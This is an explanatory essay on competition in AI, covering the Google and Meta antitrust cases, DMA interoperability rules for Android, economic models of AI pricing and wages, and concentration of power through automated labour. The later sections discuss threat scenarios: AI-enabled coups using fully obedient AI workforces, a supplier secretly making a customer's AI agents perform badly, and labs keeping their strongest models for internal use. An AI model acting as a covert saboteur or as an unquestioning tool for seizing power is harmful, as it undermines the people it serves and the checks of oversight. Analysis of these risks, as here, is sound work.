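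Both sides have appealed to the federal appeals court in Washington. Google wants the court to overturn the monopolization finding, arguing that it competed on the merits (MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026)). The enforcers want the court to uphold the finding but reverse Mehta's decision to let Google keep sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others (MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026)). The states argue that without a ban on payments, Google is "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" (Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*).

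Six years after the government sued Google, the rules for distributing Gemini in the United States are still unsettled. The Justice Department and Google jointly asked for oral argument in the appeal as soon as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. In October they were still arguing in the lower court about how to carry out the remedy. In Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*, Google accuses the enforcers of demanding more than Mehta ordered.

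### Rival chatbots on WhatsApp

The European Commission can act sooner because EU law lets it impose temporary measures while it investigates. It rarely uses this power, but did so against Meta in June 2026.

Businesses connect their systems to WhatsApp through an interface that Meta opened to companies of all sizes in May 2022. AI assistants later used it, including Luzia in 2023 and ChatGPT in late 2024, so people could message them like any other contact. In October 2025 Meta announced a ban on general-purpose assistants other than Meta AI. The ban applied to new providers immediately and to existing ones from 15 January 2026.

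The Commission opened an investigation in December. In March 2026 Meta let the assistants back in but charged them for each message. Schrepel (2026), in *The price of an open door (WhatsApp AI assistants, AT.41034)*, gives the fee as between €0.0490 and €0.1323, depending on the country. At ten replies a day, a single user would cost an assistant's developer

$$300 \times 0.0490 = €14.70 \quad \text{to} \quad 300 \times 0.1323 = €39.69$$

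a month, before the developer had paid for any computing. Few free services could survive that. The Commission treated the fee as equivalent to the ban and ordered Meta to restore free access on the old terms within five working days (European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026)).

The order lasts until the investigation ends, or June 2029 at the latest. Ribera (2026), in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*, said that without it the market could tip before the Commission reached a decision. Meta promised to appeal and complained that the Commission was letting OpenAI and other very large companies use for free a service that ordinary European businesses pay for (Chan (2026), in *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*).

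Meta's better legal argument is that assistants don't need WhatsApp. Under the 1998 Bronner judgment, a dominant company that refuses to share its infrastructure generally breaks EU law only if rivals can't do without it. ChatGPT can do without WhatsApp. But in its 2025 judgment on Google's Android Auto, the EU's highest court held that this condition doesn't apply to a platform its owner built for others to use. Schrepel found that the WhatsApp order was the first Commission decision to rely on that ruling.

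That makes the order easier to defend in court, but it may also discourage companies from ever opening an interface to outsiders, since they now know they may not be able to close it again or charge what they like. Still, the Commission's concern about timing is fair, because a start-up such as Luzia that relies on WhatsApp to reach users might not survive a long investigation.

In July 2025 the Italian competition authority opened a case over a different practice, Meta's decision to build Meta AI into WhatsApp without users asking for it. Wolters Kluwer's *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures in its Abuse of Dominance* describes the theory as tying, in which a company uses a product people already have to push another on them. Restoring ChatGPT's access to WhatsApp wouldn't remove the advantage Meta AI gets from being built into the app.

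### Assistants on Android phones

A rival assistant can be available on a phone and still be much less useful than the one from the operating system's owner. Scott Morton explains that an assistant needs the operating system to let users summon it quickly, and to let it see what is on the screen and in other apps, act in those apps, such as to book a taxi, and run fast enough to be worth using. Android reserved important features at each of these steps for Google's own services. For example, "Hey Google" relies on a low-power chip that listens continuously and that rivals couldn't use. Android also let only one assistant at a time have central access to data from a user's apps.

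The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) deals with this without requiring an antitrust case. It imposes standing duties on "gatekeepers", the large platforms through which businesses reach consumers. Gatekeepers must, for example, give rivals the same access to operating-system features as their own services get, free of charge. On 16 July 2026 the Commission told Google how to comply for AI assistants. Users will be able to call up a rival assistant by voice and let it act in other apps. A separate decision requires Google to share anonymised search data with other search engines and with chatbots that offer search, at a price set by a formula. The data sharing starts in January 2027, and the Commission expects Android users to see the benefits starting in July 2027 (European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026)).

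Google kept some control over five of the most valuable features, including access to data from other apps and the ability to operate them. To use these features, a rival must pass a certification process that Google or a body it approves will run. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) criticizes this as handing discretion back to the gatekeeper, and notes that the Commission had rejected similar discretion for Apple. Some of the conditions are vague, such as being adequately protected against the main risks of AI agents. Some screening makes sense for software that can read someone's messages and spend their money, but Google has an obvious interest in being slow or strict. The Commission also postponed most deadlines from early 2027 to August 2027, and the one for voice activation to August 2028.

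Google has challenged both decisions in the EU's General Court, saying that they weaken privacy safeguards and create security risks (Telecompaper's *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data*).

Apple is basing its next generation of AI models on Gemini and reportedly pays Google about $1 billion a year. Scott Morton wants the Commission to investigate the deal, because it could close the iPhone to other AI developers while Google favours Gemini on Android. She points out that the payment is hard to interpret, since Google already pays Apple more than $20 billion a year for search and could add to that sum. The US ban on exclusive contracts explicitly covers the Gemini app, but it is less clear how it applies to Gemini models in Siri.

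Scott Morton also predicts that equal access will attract AI entrepreneurs to Europe. Perhaps it will, but the first visible effect on iPhone users has been a longer wait for the new Siri. Apple announced the EU delay in June 2026 and blamed the DMA.

### Whether people follow the defaults

ChatGPT's success is the hardest fact to reconcile with the platform analogy. OpenAI had no phone, browser or search engine when it launched the product, and in February 2026 it reported more than 900 million weekly users. The same month, Google reported more than 750 million monthly users of the Gemini app. These figures understate ChatGPT's lead because monthly counts include infrequent users whom most weekly counts miss.

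Gemini's growth fits the theory better. Google reported 400 million monthly users in May 2025, then promoted the app through Android and its other products. But Gemini's models also improved a great deal, and a popular image generator brought in many new users in the autumn of 2025, so it is hard to say how much of the growth came from distribution.

Microsoft had excellent distribution but gained less from it. In January 2026 it reported 15 million paid Copilot seats at companies with more than 450 million paid seats for its office software, or about 3 percent. A long-standing relationship with a customer therefore isn't enough to sell an assistant, though businesses pay extra for that version of Copilot, so its sales don't show what a free bundle would do. Claude grew largely through programmers and businesses, who compare tools more carefully than someone setting up a new phone.

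Consumers can also take up a different assistant quickly. Around the start of March 2026, when Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was in the news, Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store. Downloading one app doesn't mean giving up another, though, and most people seem to settle on one assistant. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz estimated in late 2025 that fewer than 10 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users also visited another leading developer's assistant. This habit currently protects ChatGPT more than it protects any Google product.

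Memory could strengthen the habit, because an assistant that has learned about someone's work and family over two years gives better answers than one that starts from nothing. Anthropic offers a tool that imports what another assistant has stored about a user, and if such tools work well, memory will do little to lock users in. Agents are harder to replace. A company that has connected one to its email, files and payment systems would have to repeat the security checks and rebuild its procedures to switch to another.

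Scott Morton expects user interactions to improve Google's AI, as queries improved its search results. Goldstein and Salib, who criticize the natural-monopoly argument, think user data matters little. If they are right, a developer that loses the default on phones can still build an equally good assistant. But it would have fewer customers to pay for the next training run, so losing the default could weaken it.

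### Companies inside and outside the theory

| Company | Main outlets it controls | How the distribution theory applies |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Android, Chrome, its search page | Fully, since it also builds a frontier model |
| Apple | The iPhone's operating system | It can decide which assistants work well, but it uses Google's models |
| Microsoft | Windows and office software | Mostly through bundling for business customers |
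| Meta | WhatsApp, Instagram, Facebook | Through messaging and social apps |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT | So far mainly as a company that others could shut out |
| Anthropic | No large consumer outlet | As a company that others could shut out, and hardly at all for sales to software developers |

The theory therefore doesn't cover two of the leading frontier developers, except as victims. It also barely applies when a bank or software company buys a model directly from its developer, because the sale doesn't go through a phone or search page.

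OpenAI could gain control of distribution if people began to shop and book travel through ChatGPT, because it would then decide which sellers they saw, much as Google does now. The DMA has a category for virtual assistants, but the Commission does not appear to have designated one. Gemini isn't among the eight Google services the Commission listed in July. ChatGPT is so far only a beneficiary of the Act, because OpenAI can request Google's search data as a chatbot provider.

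OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature in 2025, well above the 45 million needed for the Digital Markets Act to presume that a service is a gateway. But the presumption also requires 10,000 business users a year, and a service must normally meet both thresholds for three years running. OpenAI launched the search feature only in October 2024. The European Commission can designate a service sooner, but only after a market investigation.

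## What market power over AI does to wages and prices

Search engines and phones compete with other products, but AI also competes with workers, because a company can often buy an AI service instead of paying someone to do the same job. A firm with market power over AI can therefore affect both what people pay for goods and what they earn.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (2025), Athey and Scott Morton worked out these effects for a country that buys its AI from a foreign monopolist. They wrote the paper for a conference whose organizers, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, asked economists to assume that AI as capable as the brightest people already existed (*Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*).

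### A country that imports its AI

Athey and Scott Morton treat AI like imported oil. Firms pay for it, and the money leaves the country. Their model economy has two sectors, which sell only at home. In one, many firms make slightly different products and can use AI. The other, which might consist of services such as care homes, can't use AI. Both sectors employ skilled and unskilled workers.

Each firm in the first sector either keeps its old method or adopts AI, which replaces all its unskilled workers and some or none of its skilled ones. When every firm adopts AI, the unskilled workers have to find jobs in services. The number of skilled workers there is limited, so each extra unskilled worker adds less output and their wage falls. Everyone in the model still has a job, which is probably optimistic.

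The AI seller can charge firms in two ways. A usage fee rises with each unit a firm produces, so it raises the price of the firm's products. An access fee is a fixed sum for using AI at all. It makes running a business more expensive, so fewer firms enter and customers have less choice.

### How double harm arises

Firms in this economy have already made an all-or-nothing switch to AI, so when the fee rises moderately, they don't use less AI and hire more people, but they do charge more for their products. Displaced workers therefore suffer what Athey and Scott Morton call "double harm". Their wages fall when cheap AI arrives, and those wages buy less when the seller raises its fee.

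These harms don't always happen. Cheap AI also makes products cheaper, so the first occurs only if wages fall by more than the workers' cost of living. The second occurs only if displaced workers spend a good part of their income on products made with AI and the fee stays low enough that firms don't return to the old method.

A higher fee also helps unskilled workers in one way. It shrinks the AI-using sector, and some of its skilled workers move into services, where they make unskilled workers more productive. This gain can outweigh the higher prices if services need the two kinds of worker in fixed proportions, but it disappears if the two are fully interchangeable, and everyone's real wage (what the wage can buy) falls. In that case, though, crowding into services wouldn't have cut the unskilled wage. Unskilled workers are therefore hurt by both the crowding and the higher fee only if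 the two kinds of worker are partly interchangeable, and nobody has measured whether real economies are in that range.

Athey and Scott Morton also find double harm in a more conventional trade model, where the country sells everything at world prices, but under more unusual conditions. The result requires the industry that uses AI to shift from relying mainly on unskilled workers to relying on skilled ones, and then back again, as AI gets cheaper.

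### The replaced worker's wage as a limit on price

The AI seller can't charge whatever it likes, because a firm can always hire people instead. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each unit of a product takes $10 of skilled labour and an hour of work by a clerk paid $20, and that AI can replace the clerk. Once all firms have adopted AI, clerks can earn only $15 an hour elsewhere.

The seller might hope to charge almost $20, the clerk's old wage. But at that price a firm could go back to hiring clerks, who now cost $15. With no access fee, the most the seller can charge is the cost of the old method at the new wages, minus the skilled labour that the firm still needs:

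$$(10 + 15) - 10 = \$15$$

Suppose also that clerks spend 30 percent of their income on these products, that the products' prices move in line with costs, and that other prices stay the same. If AI costs $4 per unit, the clerk's real wage compared with its old level is

$$\frac{15/20}{(14/30)^{0.3}} \approx 0.94$$

| | Clerk's wage | Cost per unit | Clerk's real wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | $20 | $30 | 100 |
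| AI at $4 | $15 | $14 | 94 |
| AI at $15 | $15 | $25 | 79 |

The clerk loses 6 percent of their purchasing power when AI is cheap and 21 percent when the seller charges all it can. At that maximum fee of $15, the product costs $5 less to make than before AI. The clerk's wage also fell by $5, so customers get none of the saving from the technology. The illustration holds the clerk's wage at $15, though in Athey and Scott Morton's full model it would recover slightly as the fee rose.

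They find that a monopolist will usually charge up to the limit, unless doing so would shrink national income too much. A higher fee can therefore take back part of what displaced workers gain from government help. If retraining raised the clerk's wage elsewhere to $18, the seller could raise its fee to $18 too. The clerk's real wage would then rise from 79 to 92, but it would reach 95 if the fee stayed at $15.

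The limit also depends on whether firms can go back to the old method. Athey and Scott Morton warn that a country may lose skills and organizations that are expensive to rebuild. If restoring a clerical department added $5 to the cost of each unit, the seller could charge $20, as much as the clerk earned before AI.

Other economists now model the seller in a similar way. In *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026), a monopolist sets its price knowing that wages will respond. The model also includes jobs in AI production, which some displaced workers can take.

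### Why capping one fee doesn't work

When the seller also charges an access fee, the limit becomes

$$p \le m\left(\frac{F}{F+\phi}\right)^{\frac{1}{\sigma-1}} - s$$

Here $p$ is the usage fee and $\phi$ is the access fee. At current wages, the old method costs $m$ per unit ($25 in the illustration), and $s$ is the $10 of skilled labour that AI users still need. $F$ is each firm's other fixed costs, and $\sigma$ measures how readily customers switch between products. A firm that doesn't use AI avoids the access fee, so a seller that charges a higher access fee must accept a lower usage fee.

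Suppose a regulator caps the usage fee at $4, and $\sigma$ is 3. The seller can now charge any access fee that satisfies

$$4 \le 25\sqrt{\frac{F}{F+\phi}} - 10$$

which allows a fee of about $2.2F$. If national income stays the same, this drives out more than two-thirds of the firms. Each remaining product is much cheaper, but on the model's measure of living costs, the loss of variety exactly cancels the benefit. Customers are no better off than when the usage fee was $15, and the seller takes in about as much money as it did then. Athey and Scott Morton conclude that a regulator would have to limit both fees.

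Many developers buy AI by the token and pay no access fee. But Toulouse School of Economics' *How should AI be priced?* describes plans in which customers commit to a minimum level of spending. For a small firm that wouldn't otherwise spend that much, the commitment works much like an access fee.

### What a socially minded monopolist would charge

OpenAI and Anthropic both say they want to benefit humanity as well as make money. Lehr and Restrepo (2025), in *The Price of Intelligence*, ask what price a monopolist with such aims should set. They start from Lerner's rule for a firm that cares only about profit:

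$$\frac{P - MC}{P} = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

Here $P$ is the price, $MC$ is the cost of supplying one more unit, and $\varepsilon$ is the price elasticity, or how strongly customers cut back when the price rises. For a socially minded firm, Lehr and Restrepo replace the 1 on the right with a number that reflects the firm's goals besides profit. Wanting more people to have access to AI lowers the number, and wanting to avoid sudden wage cuts raises it. Concern about inequality can move it either way, depending on whether the AI replaces poor or rich workers.

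They then apply the formula to 525 American occupations. For each one, they assume that an AI does the job exactly as well as a person at half the cost, and that workers leave the occupation at a rate of 4 percent a year. The results are markups over the cost of supplying the AI.

| What the firm cares about | Markup at launch | Markup in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Profit only | About 32% | 50% |
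| Profit and wider access | About 15% | 20% |
| Profit, access, inequality and stable wages | 33% for low-paid jobs, 15% for high-paid ones | 20% |
| No special weight on profit (a government planner) | 7% for low-paid jobs, under 1% for high-paid ones | 0% |

The profit-maximizer's markup rises over time because its main competitors are workers, who gradually leave the occupation. It charges about 66 percent of the old wage at launch and eventually 75 percent.

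Lehr and Restrepo conclude that an AI monopolist that wants to do good should mostly price closer to cost instead of using its market power. The possible exception is the first few years, when a higher price gives workers, especially those in low-paid jobs, time to move to other work. Inequality hardly affects the results, because low-paid workers often don't live in poor households. The average cashier's household is at the 42nd percentile of income, and many of the poorest households have no earnings to lose.

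The size of the exception depends on competition and on how much weight the firm gives to stable wages, a weight Lehr and Restrepo simply chose. When several AI companies compete, prices are already close to cost, so cutting them further does little good and the worry about disruption matters more. This competitive case may describe today's market for models better than their monopoly case does.

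The paper discloses that Restrepo belongs to Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council. The paper's main advice would cost a dominant AI company money, but its argument against taxing AI is more convenient for the industry. The argument is that monopoly pricing already limits how much people use AI.

Both papers find that monopoly pricing makes a country poorer overall, but they reach different conclusions about workers. In Lehr and Restrepo's model, expensive AI protects workers because firms shift part of the work back to people. In Athey and Scott Morton's model, firms have replaced an entire type of worker and don't reverse that when the price of AI rises moderately. The first model fits a call centre that splits calls between AI and staff, while the second fits one that has closed its staffed lines.

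According to Agrawal and colleagues, Restrepo suggests in a separate chapter that wages may, in the long run, converge to the cost of the computing that can replicate human skills. If one company controlled the price of that computing, it would in effect set wages.

### What the models leave out

Catherine Tucker, an MIT economist who discussed Athey and Scott Morton's paper at the conference, thinks the danger depends on how AI companies make money. In *Monetizing AI* (2025), a Technology Policy Institute podcast, she describes the fear of a "double whammy", in which workers lose their jobs and a monopolist then takes the gains from AI. She thinks this fits a world of subscriptions whose price can rise without limit, and that most consumers would lose much less if advertisers paid instead. She recalls that in the 1990s people expected Microsoft to charge companies such as Disney for a place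 in its browser's menu of "channels", but advertising eventually paid for most of the web.

This is a good objection for consumer chatbots, but it's weaker for the case Athey and Scott Morton chose, in which businesses buy AI to replace staff, because advertising seems unlikely to pay for an insurer's claims processing. Tucker accepts that when AI is sold to businesses, the outcome depends on competition among the AI sellers and among their customers.

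In both papers, workers own little of the AI industry. Athey and Scott Morton assume the fees go abroad, while Lehr and Restrepo assume the profits go to a small group of financiers. The first assumption fits most countries better than the United States, where some of the profit goes to pension savers and some to the government as tax. Athey and Scott Morton say it can still be a useful approximation when profits reach few people at home. Broad ownership would reduce the second harm, though a displaced clerk with no savings would gain little from it.

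Both models also leave out politics. Athey and Scott Morton mention that concentrated ownership could make AI companies harder to tax. Workers whom nobody needs may also lose political leverage. Neither model accounts for AI speeding up the development of better AI. A lab might gain more by keeping its best AI for its own research than by selling it at any price a customer would pay, and a model of fees can't capture that.

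### Whether 2026 data test the theory

So far, AI prices don't look like those of a monopolist charging up to the wage of the worker AI replaces. Demirer and colleagues found that the price of a given level of AI ability has fallen roughly a thousandfold, while wages have not fallen in a similar way. But Fradkin reported in a talk at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2025) that average prices, weighted by use, had stayed roughly flat, presumably because customers kept moving to better models. A proper test would compare the price of completing a task with AI to the wage of someone who could do it. Prices per token aren't enough for this comparison, because one task may take a hundred times as many tokens as another.

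The evidence on workers is less clear. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses US survey data up to September 2026. It estimates that young workers' employment fell by about 4 percent in relative terms in the period since July 2025, but the margin of error runs from a fall of about 18 percent to a rise of about 11 percent. The study covers jobs, not wages. Some of the decline in exposed occupations may have causes other than AI, since *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) finds that it began before the technology was widely available.

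Researchers disagree about which jobs are exposed to AI. *Who Uses AI?* (2026) compares exposure measures based on different records of AI use. With data from February 2026, the estimated effect of exposure is clearly negative when the measure is based on consumers' conversations with Claude, but positive and not statistically significant when it is based on businesses' direct use of Anthropic's models.

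To separate the effect of market power on wages from the effect of AI itself, economists would need a case where AI became much more expensive in one country but not in a similar one, perhaps because a major supplier withdrew. If Lehr and Restrepo are right about how firms behave, employers would shift work back to people, and pay in jobs exposed to AI would recover. If Athey and Scott Morton are right, firms would rehire few people and pass the higher cost on to their customers, including the workers they had already replaced.

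## What control of automated labor adds to market power

The models of wages and fees cover what an AI company can charge. Writers on power concentration worry about what the people who run such a company could do with AI themselves. They think this makes AI different in kind from search engines, social networks and cloud computing, and they make four claims: AI can replace many kinds of work at once, large undertakings will no longer need the consent of many employees, AI that improves AI can widen a lead, and a company can use its best models itself instead of selling them. These claims are largely independent, and some could be true even of an industry with dozens of competitors.

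### Many kinds of work at once

Older machines mostly replaced one kind of work at a time. Hadshar gives the examples of water mills, which replaced hand milling, and the printing press, which replaced scribes and helped move power from the church to city merchants. People who lost such work could often move to jobs that needed more thinking. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the Oxford economist Carvalho doubts that displaced workers could do this again, because AI competes with people at thinking itself. In the worst case Carvalho explores, a few AI companies control much of the world's cognitive labour. Korinek and Vipra describe a scenario, which they call speculative, in which AI can do any mental task and robots can do the physical ones, so the market for AI models would be "the entire economy".

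Some AI products already cover several professions. Angelo (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort*, reports that Anthropic released its Claude Cowork product in February with plug-ins for sales and finance, and soon added others for human resources and investment banking. The first release set off a trillion-dollar fall in software shares, which is evidence of what investors expected but doesn't measure how many people AI replaced. Amazon also moved from books into delivery and cloud computing, but it had to hire people and build facilities for each new business. Anthropic needed much less to offer the same model to another department.

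Forecasts of full automation are not very reliable. Hadshar cites a survey in which AI researchers gave a 50 percent chance that AI could do all human tasks by 2047, but all human occupations only by 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. The 69-year gap suggests that the answers depended heavily on the wording of the questions. The survey also dates from 2023, before the first reasoning models.

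A search engine or social network can ruin a business that depends on it for customers, but the business keeps its staff and their skills. Cloud computing is a closer comparison to automated labour. In January 2021 Amazon stopped hosting the social network Parler, which was then offline for about a month. Carvalho describes the AI version as a labour strike that an AI company could launch against a firm or even a whole country by denying access to its models. The company could also secretly make a disfavoured customer's AI agents work badly, which the customer might find hard to prove, much as websites struggle to prove that a search engine has demoted them.

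An AI supplier could also raise its price once a customer couldn't easily go back to human staff. Economists call this the hold-up problem. The supplier can do this only if the leading suppliers act together or it is well ahead of the others, because otherwise the customer can switch. Carvalho accepts that threats to deny access would become ineffective if AI were cheap enough for small organizations to run themselves, since nobody can remotely switch off an open-weight model on the customer's own computers.

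### Employees who can refuse

The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon employs about 1.5 million. Hadshar points out that anyone who wants to do something on this scale today has to convince many people that it is good, or at least acceptable, but someone with an AI workforce wouldn't have to.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) explains why control of automated labor matters politically. Even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse an order, resign or tell the press. One of the paper's examples is the Saturday Night Massacre of 1973, when President Nixon ordered his attorney general to fire the prosecutor investigating Watergate. The attorney general resigned instead, and his deputy also refused. The next in line, Robert Bork, carried out the order. The refusals hurt Nixon badly, but a leader who needs only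 one willing subordinate can usually find one, and an AI workforce could consist entirely of willing subordinates.

This check has applied to technology companies too. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and Google let the contract expire. When OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within days. People disagree about whether the employees were right, but they had a say in both cases because the companies couldn't run without them.

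Small teams have had enormous reach before. WhatsApp had 55 employees and 450 million users when Facebook agreed to buy it in 2014. But those employees ran a messaging service that people chose to use, and they could not have used it to staff a bank, a ministry or an army.

Davidson and colleagues don't expect AI systems to be slavishly loyal by default. They think there will be pressure to train models to obey the law, especially in governments and armed forces. If a thousand employees decide separately whether to follow an order, a few will probably object, whereas a thousand copies of the same model will probably all do the same thing, because one training decision can determine how every copy responds. A model that reliably refuses unlawful orders could be a better check than a line of officials, but someone has to decide to train it that way and then not undo that training.

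Carvalho applies a similar argument to whole societies. European elites in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries shared wealth and political power partly because they feared strikes and revolts, and because they needed healthy, educated workers. If AI and robots did the work, those reasons would weaken. Carvalho notes that workers could become just as dispensable whether the AI came from one company or many competing ones.

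Governments that live on oil revenue need their citizens' work and taxes less, so they offer a rough test of what happens when a state loses its economic reason to look after its citizens. Many are autocratic, but Norway was a democracy long before it found oil and has remained one. This suggests that losing that reason needn't end democracy where institutions are already strong.

AI labs still need their employees, which gives those employees leverage. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. Anthropic based the estimate on ratings from its own models, and people supervised the work. If the estimate is roughly right, staff still led about three-quarters of the work, and a mass resignation would cripple the company.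 But employees may soon lose this leverage if Claude's share keeps growing at that rate.

### AI that improves AI

Korinek and Vipra describe an "intelligence feedback loop" that digital platforms lack, in which a lab with better internal models can use them to develop its next model faster than its competitors can. Google's search engine also improved as more people used it, but it contributed little to the design of its successor.

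They add a condition, which is that further progress must not become difficult too fast. A simple equation shows why this matters. Let $A$ be the ability of a lab's AI, and suppose that it grows at the rate

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA^{\varphi}$$

where $k$ is a constant and $\varphi$ measures how strongly better AI speeds up further improvement. Suppose a second lab follows exactly the same path six months later. If $\varphi$ is below 1, the leader's relative advantage shrinks over time. If $\varphi$ equals 1 and ability doubles every year, the leader always stays about 1.4 times as capable. If $\varphi$ is above 1, the advantage grows although the delay is still six months. For example, with $\varphi = 2$, a starting ability of 1 and $k = 1/4$, the leader is 1.25 times as capable after two years, 1.5 times after three, and twice as capable after three and a half.

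In that last example, ability would become infinite after four years, so something would have to slow it down first, perhaps a shortage of chips or the time experiments take. The equation also assumes that the follower learns nothing from the leader, but the follower can study released models and hire the leader's researchers. Nobody knows the value of $\varphi$ for AI research.

Davidson estimates a 40 percent chance that, once AI has fully automated AI research, better software alone will produce three years' worth of progress in four months. A competitor four months behind would then face a gap like the one between ChatGPT and GPT-2, an early model that struggled to write a coherent page.

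Full automation is a demanding condition. If AI does a share $p$ of the research instantly and people do the rest at their old pace, research becomes

$$\frac{1}{1-p}$$

times as fast. At 26 percent that is only 1.35 times, but it is 10 times at 90 percent and 100 times at 99 percent. The last few tasks that need people therefore matter most. METR's finding that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before suggests that AI also speeds up much of the work that people still lead.

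The chip industry has had a similar loop for decades, with designers using computers to design better computers. Intel led that industry for many years and still fell behind TSMC in manufacturing. But Intel sold its best processors, so its competitors could use them too, whereas an AI lab can keep its best research tool to itself.

### Models a lab keeps for itself

An AI model can write software, study markets, design chips or plan a lobbying campaign for the company that built it, even if the company never sells access. By comparison, a social network that nobody outside the company could join would be worthless to its owner, and a search engine with the same restriction would be worth a little more. Cloud companies also use their own technology internally, as Google did when it ran its AI chips for more than two years before renting them out. Hedge funds keep their best trading strategies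 private, but those strategies are useful only for trading.

Some delay before release is normal. Davidson and colleagues note that Anthropic developed Claude 3.5 Sonnet in early 2024 and released it in June. OpenAI demonstrated its o3 model in December 2024 and released it about four months later. Labs have also given chosen customers early access, and Korinek and Vipra mention that Duolingo, Stripe and Morgan Stanley gained an advantage over their competitors by getting GPT-4 early. Inside the labs, some employees use versions that lack the usual safety training and refuse fewer requests.

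The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* of 5 December 2026 gives a more serious example. While testing unreleased models, each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government before the public and are withholding their methods. An unreleased model can evidently find something of great strategic value before outsiders can use the model. In this case two rival companies made such discoveries and both reported them, but if only one lab had had a model this good, outsiders would have depended entirely on that lab's honesty.

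Strong competition can give an AI lab more reason to keep its AI for internal use. Suppose a lab has a limited number of chips, and an hour of AI work costs 60 cents to supply and is worth $1 to the lab's own research. If competition has pushed the market price down to 65 cents, the lab gains more by using the hour itself. A monopolist that could charge $3 would sell it. In this hypothetical case, a low market price doesn't guarantee wide access to the best AI.

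Labs also need cash. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised their cloud suppliers hundreds of billions of dollars, and they can't pay with research results. For now, this gives them a strong reason to sell access to their AI. That reason would weaken if a lab could earn more by running businesses with its AI than by renting it to others.

Davidson and colleagues expect labs to keep their models' strongest hacking and weapons-design abilities from the public, which is a sensible safety precaution. They worry that an executive might still demand unrestricted and unmonitored access, perhaps by citing productivity. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a lab is withholding a model because it is dangerous or because it is useful to the lab. Korinek and Vipra warn that measures to spread AI more widely, such as open release, may eventually conflict with safety.

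### Four giant companies with thin margins

Goldstein and Salib describe a possible future in which AI companies have enormous reach but no monopoly profit. They start from world output of about $110 trillion and assume growth of 10 percent a year until 2045:

$$110 \times 1.1^{19} \approx 673$$

They put the resulting world output at $672 trillion a year, about six times today's. In this scenario, four leading AI companies each take in $10 trillion a year, roughly 15 times what Walmart or Amazon does now. Their combined $40 trillion is about 6 percent of world output in the scenario, and about four-fifths of what all the world's workers earn today, which Davidson and colleagues roughly estimate at $50 trillion.

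Competition has cut the companies' margins to 1 percent, so each makes $100 billion in profit. Apple and Google already make about that much in a much smaller economy. If revenue stayed the same, a different margin would greatly change the companies' profits without changing how much work their AI does.

| Profit margin | Profit per company | Four companies' profit as a share of world output | Four companies' revenue as a share of world output |
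|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $100 billion | 0.06% | 6% |
| 30% | $3 trillion | 1.8% | 6% |

An antitrust economist would see little to complain about in the 1 percent case, since customers pay hardly more than the AI costs to supply. Goldstein and Salib still call the companies "immensely powerful". One can estimate what that might mean. Each company could give up its profit for a year and use 1 percent of its capacity for its own purposes. If an hour of AI work as good as a person's cost $1, that would buy 100 billion hours. At 1,800 hours per worker per year, the company would have

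$$\frac{100 \text{ billion}}{1{,}800} \approx 56 \text{ million}$$

extra workers, about 37 times as many as Amazon employs. The $1 price is invented, and at $10 an hour the number would be 5.6 million.

Customers, including governments, armies, newspapers and rival companies, would direct the other 99 percent of the work. A private workforce of 56 million is much less dangerous when everyone else commands billions of AI workers of the same quality. So the scenario is reassuring only if the four companies sell their best models. Thin margins offer little protection if they sell older models and keep better ones for themselves.

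Competition does help with another danger Hadshar and Carvalho fear, that governments will come to depend on AI companies for tax revenue and do what those companies want. In the 1 percent case, a 25 percent tax on the four companies' profits would raise $100 billion, or about 0.015 percent of world output. A government couldn't fund itself with that. It would have to tax the people and businesses that gained from cheap AI, so it would still have a reason to care how they were doing.

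The scenario has weak points. Goldstein and Salib take the 1 percent margin from American grocery stores, which don't pay for frontier research. They also argue in the essay that some market power is good because it rewards innovation, so they probably wouldn't want margins this low. Their 6 percent figure compares revenue with output, which excludes what companies buy from each other. If each AI company spent $9 trillion on chips, electricity and other purchases, the four would themselves add only $4 trillion to world output. Much of the money would go to their suppliers, and Goldstein and Salib accept that a monopolist elsewhere in the supply chain might capture the gains.

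### The neo-Brandeisian reply

Neo-Brandeisians can fairly answer that they never thought prices were the whole problem. In the debate over his 1890 act, Senator John Sherman argued that a country that wouldn't accept a king in politics shouldn't accept one over the production and sale of necessities. In 1915 Louis Brandeis told a federal commission that a large corporation could become a state within a state, too powerful for ordinary social forces to control. Railroads had already shown such power. Angelo notes that on 18 November 1883, American and Canadian railroads replaced local times with four time zones, which Congress didn't put into law until 1918.

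Antitrust thinkers have already considered power over work and politics. Khan's article on Amazon was largely about the company's power over merchants. Even Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, a leading AI lab, now voices a concern a little like Brandeis's. He said in an interview that he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with how much power had gathered in the industry "almost overnight, almost by accident".

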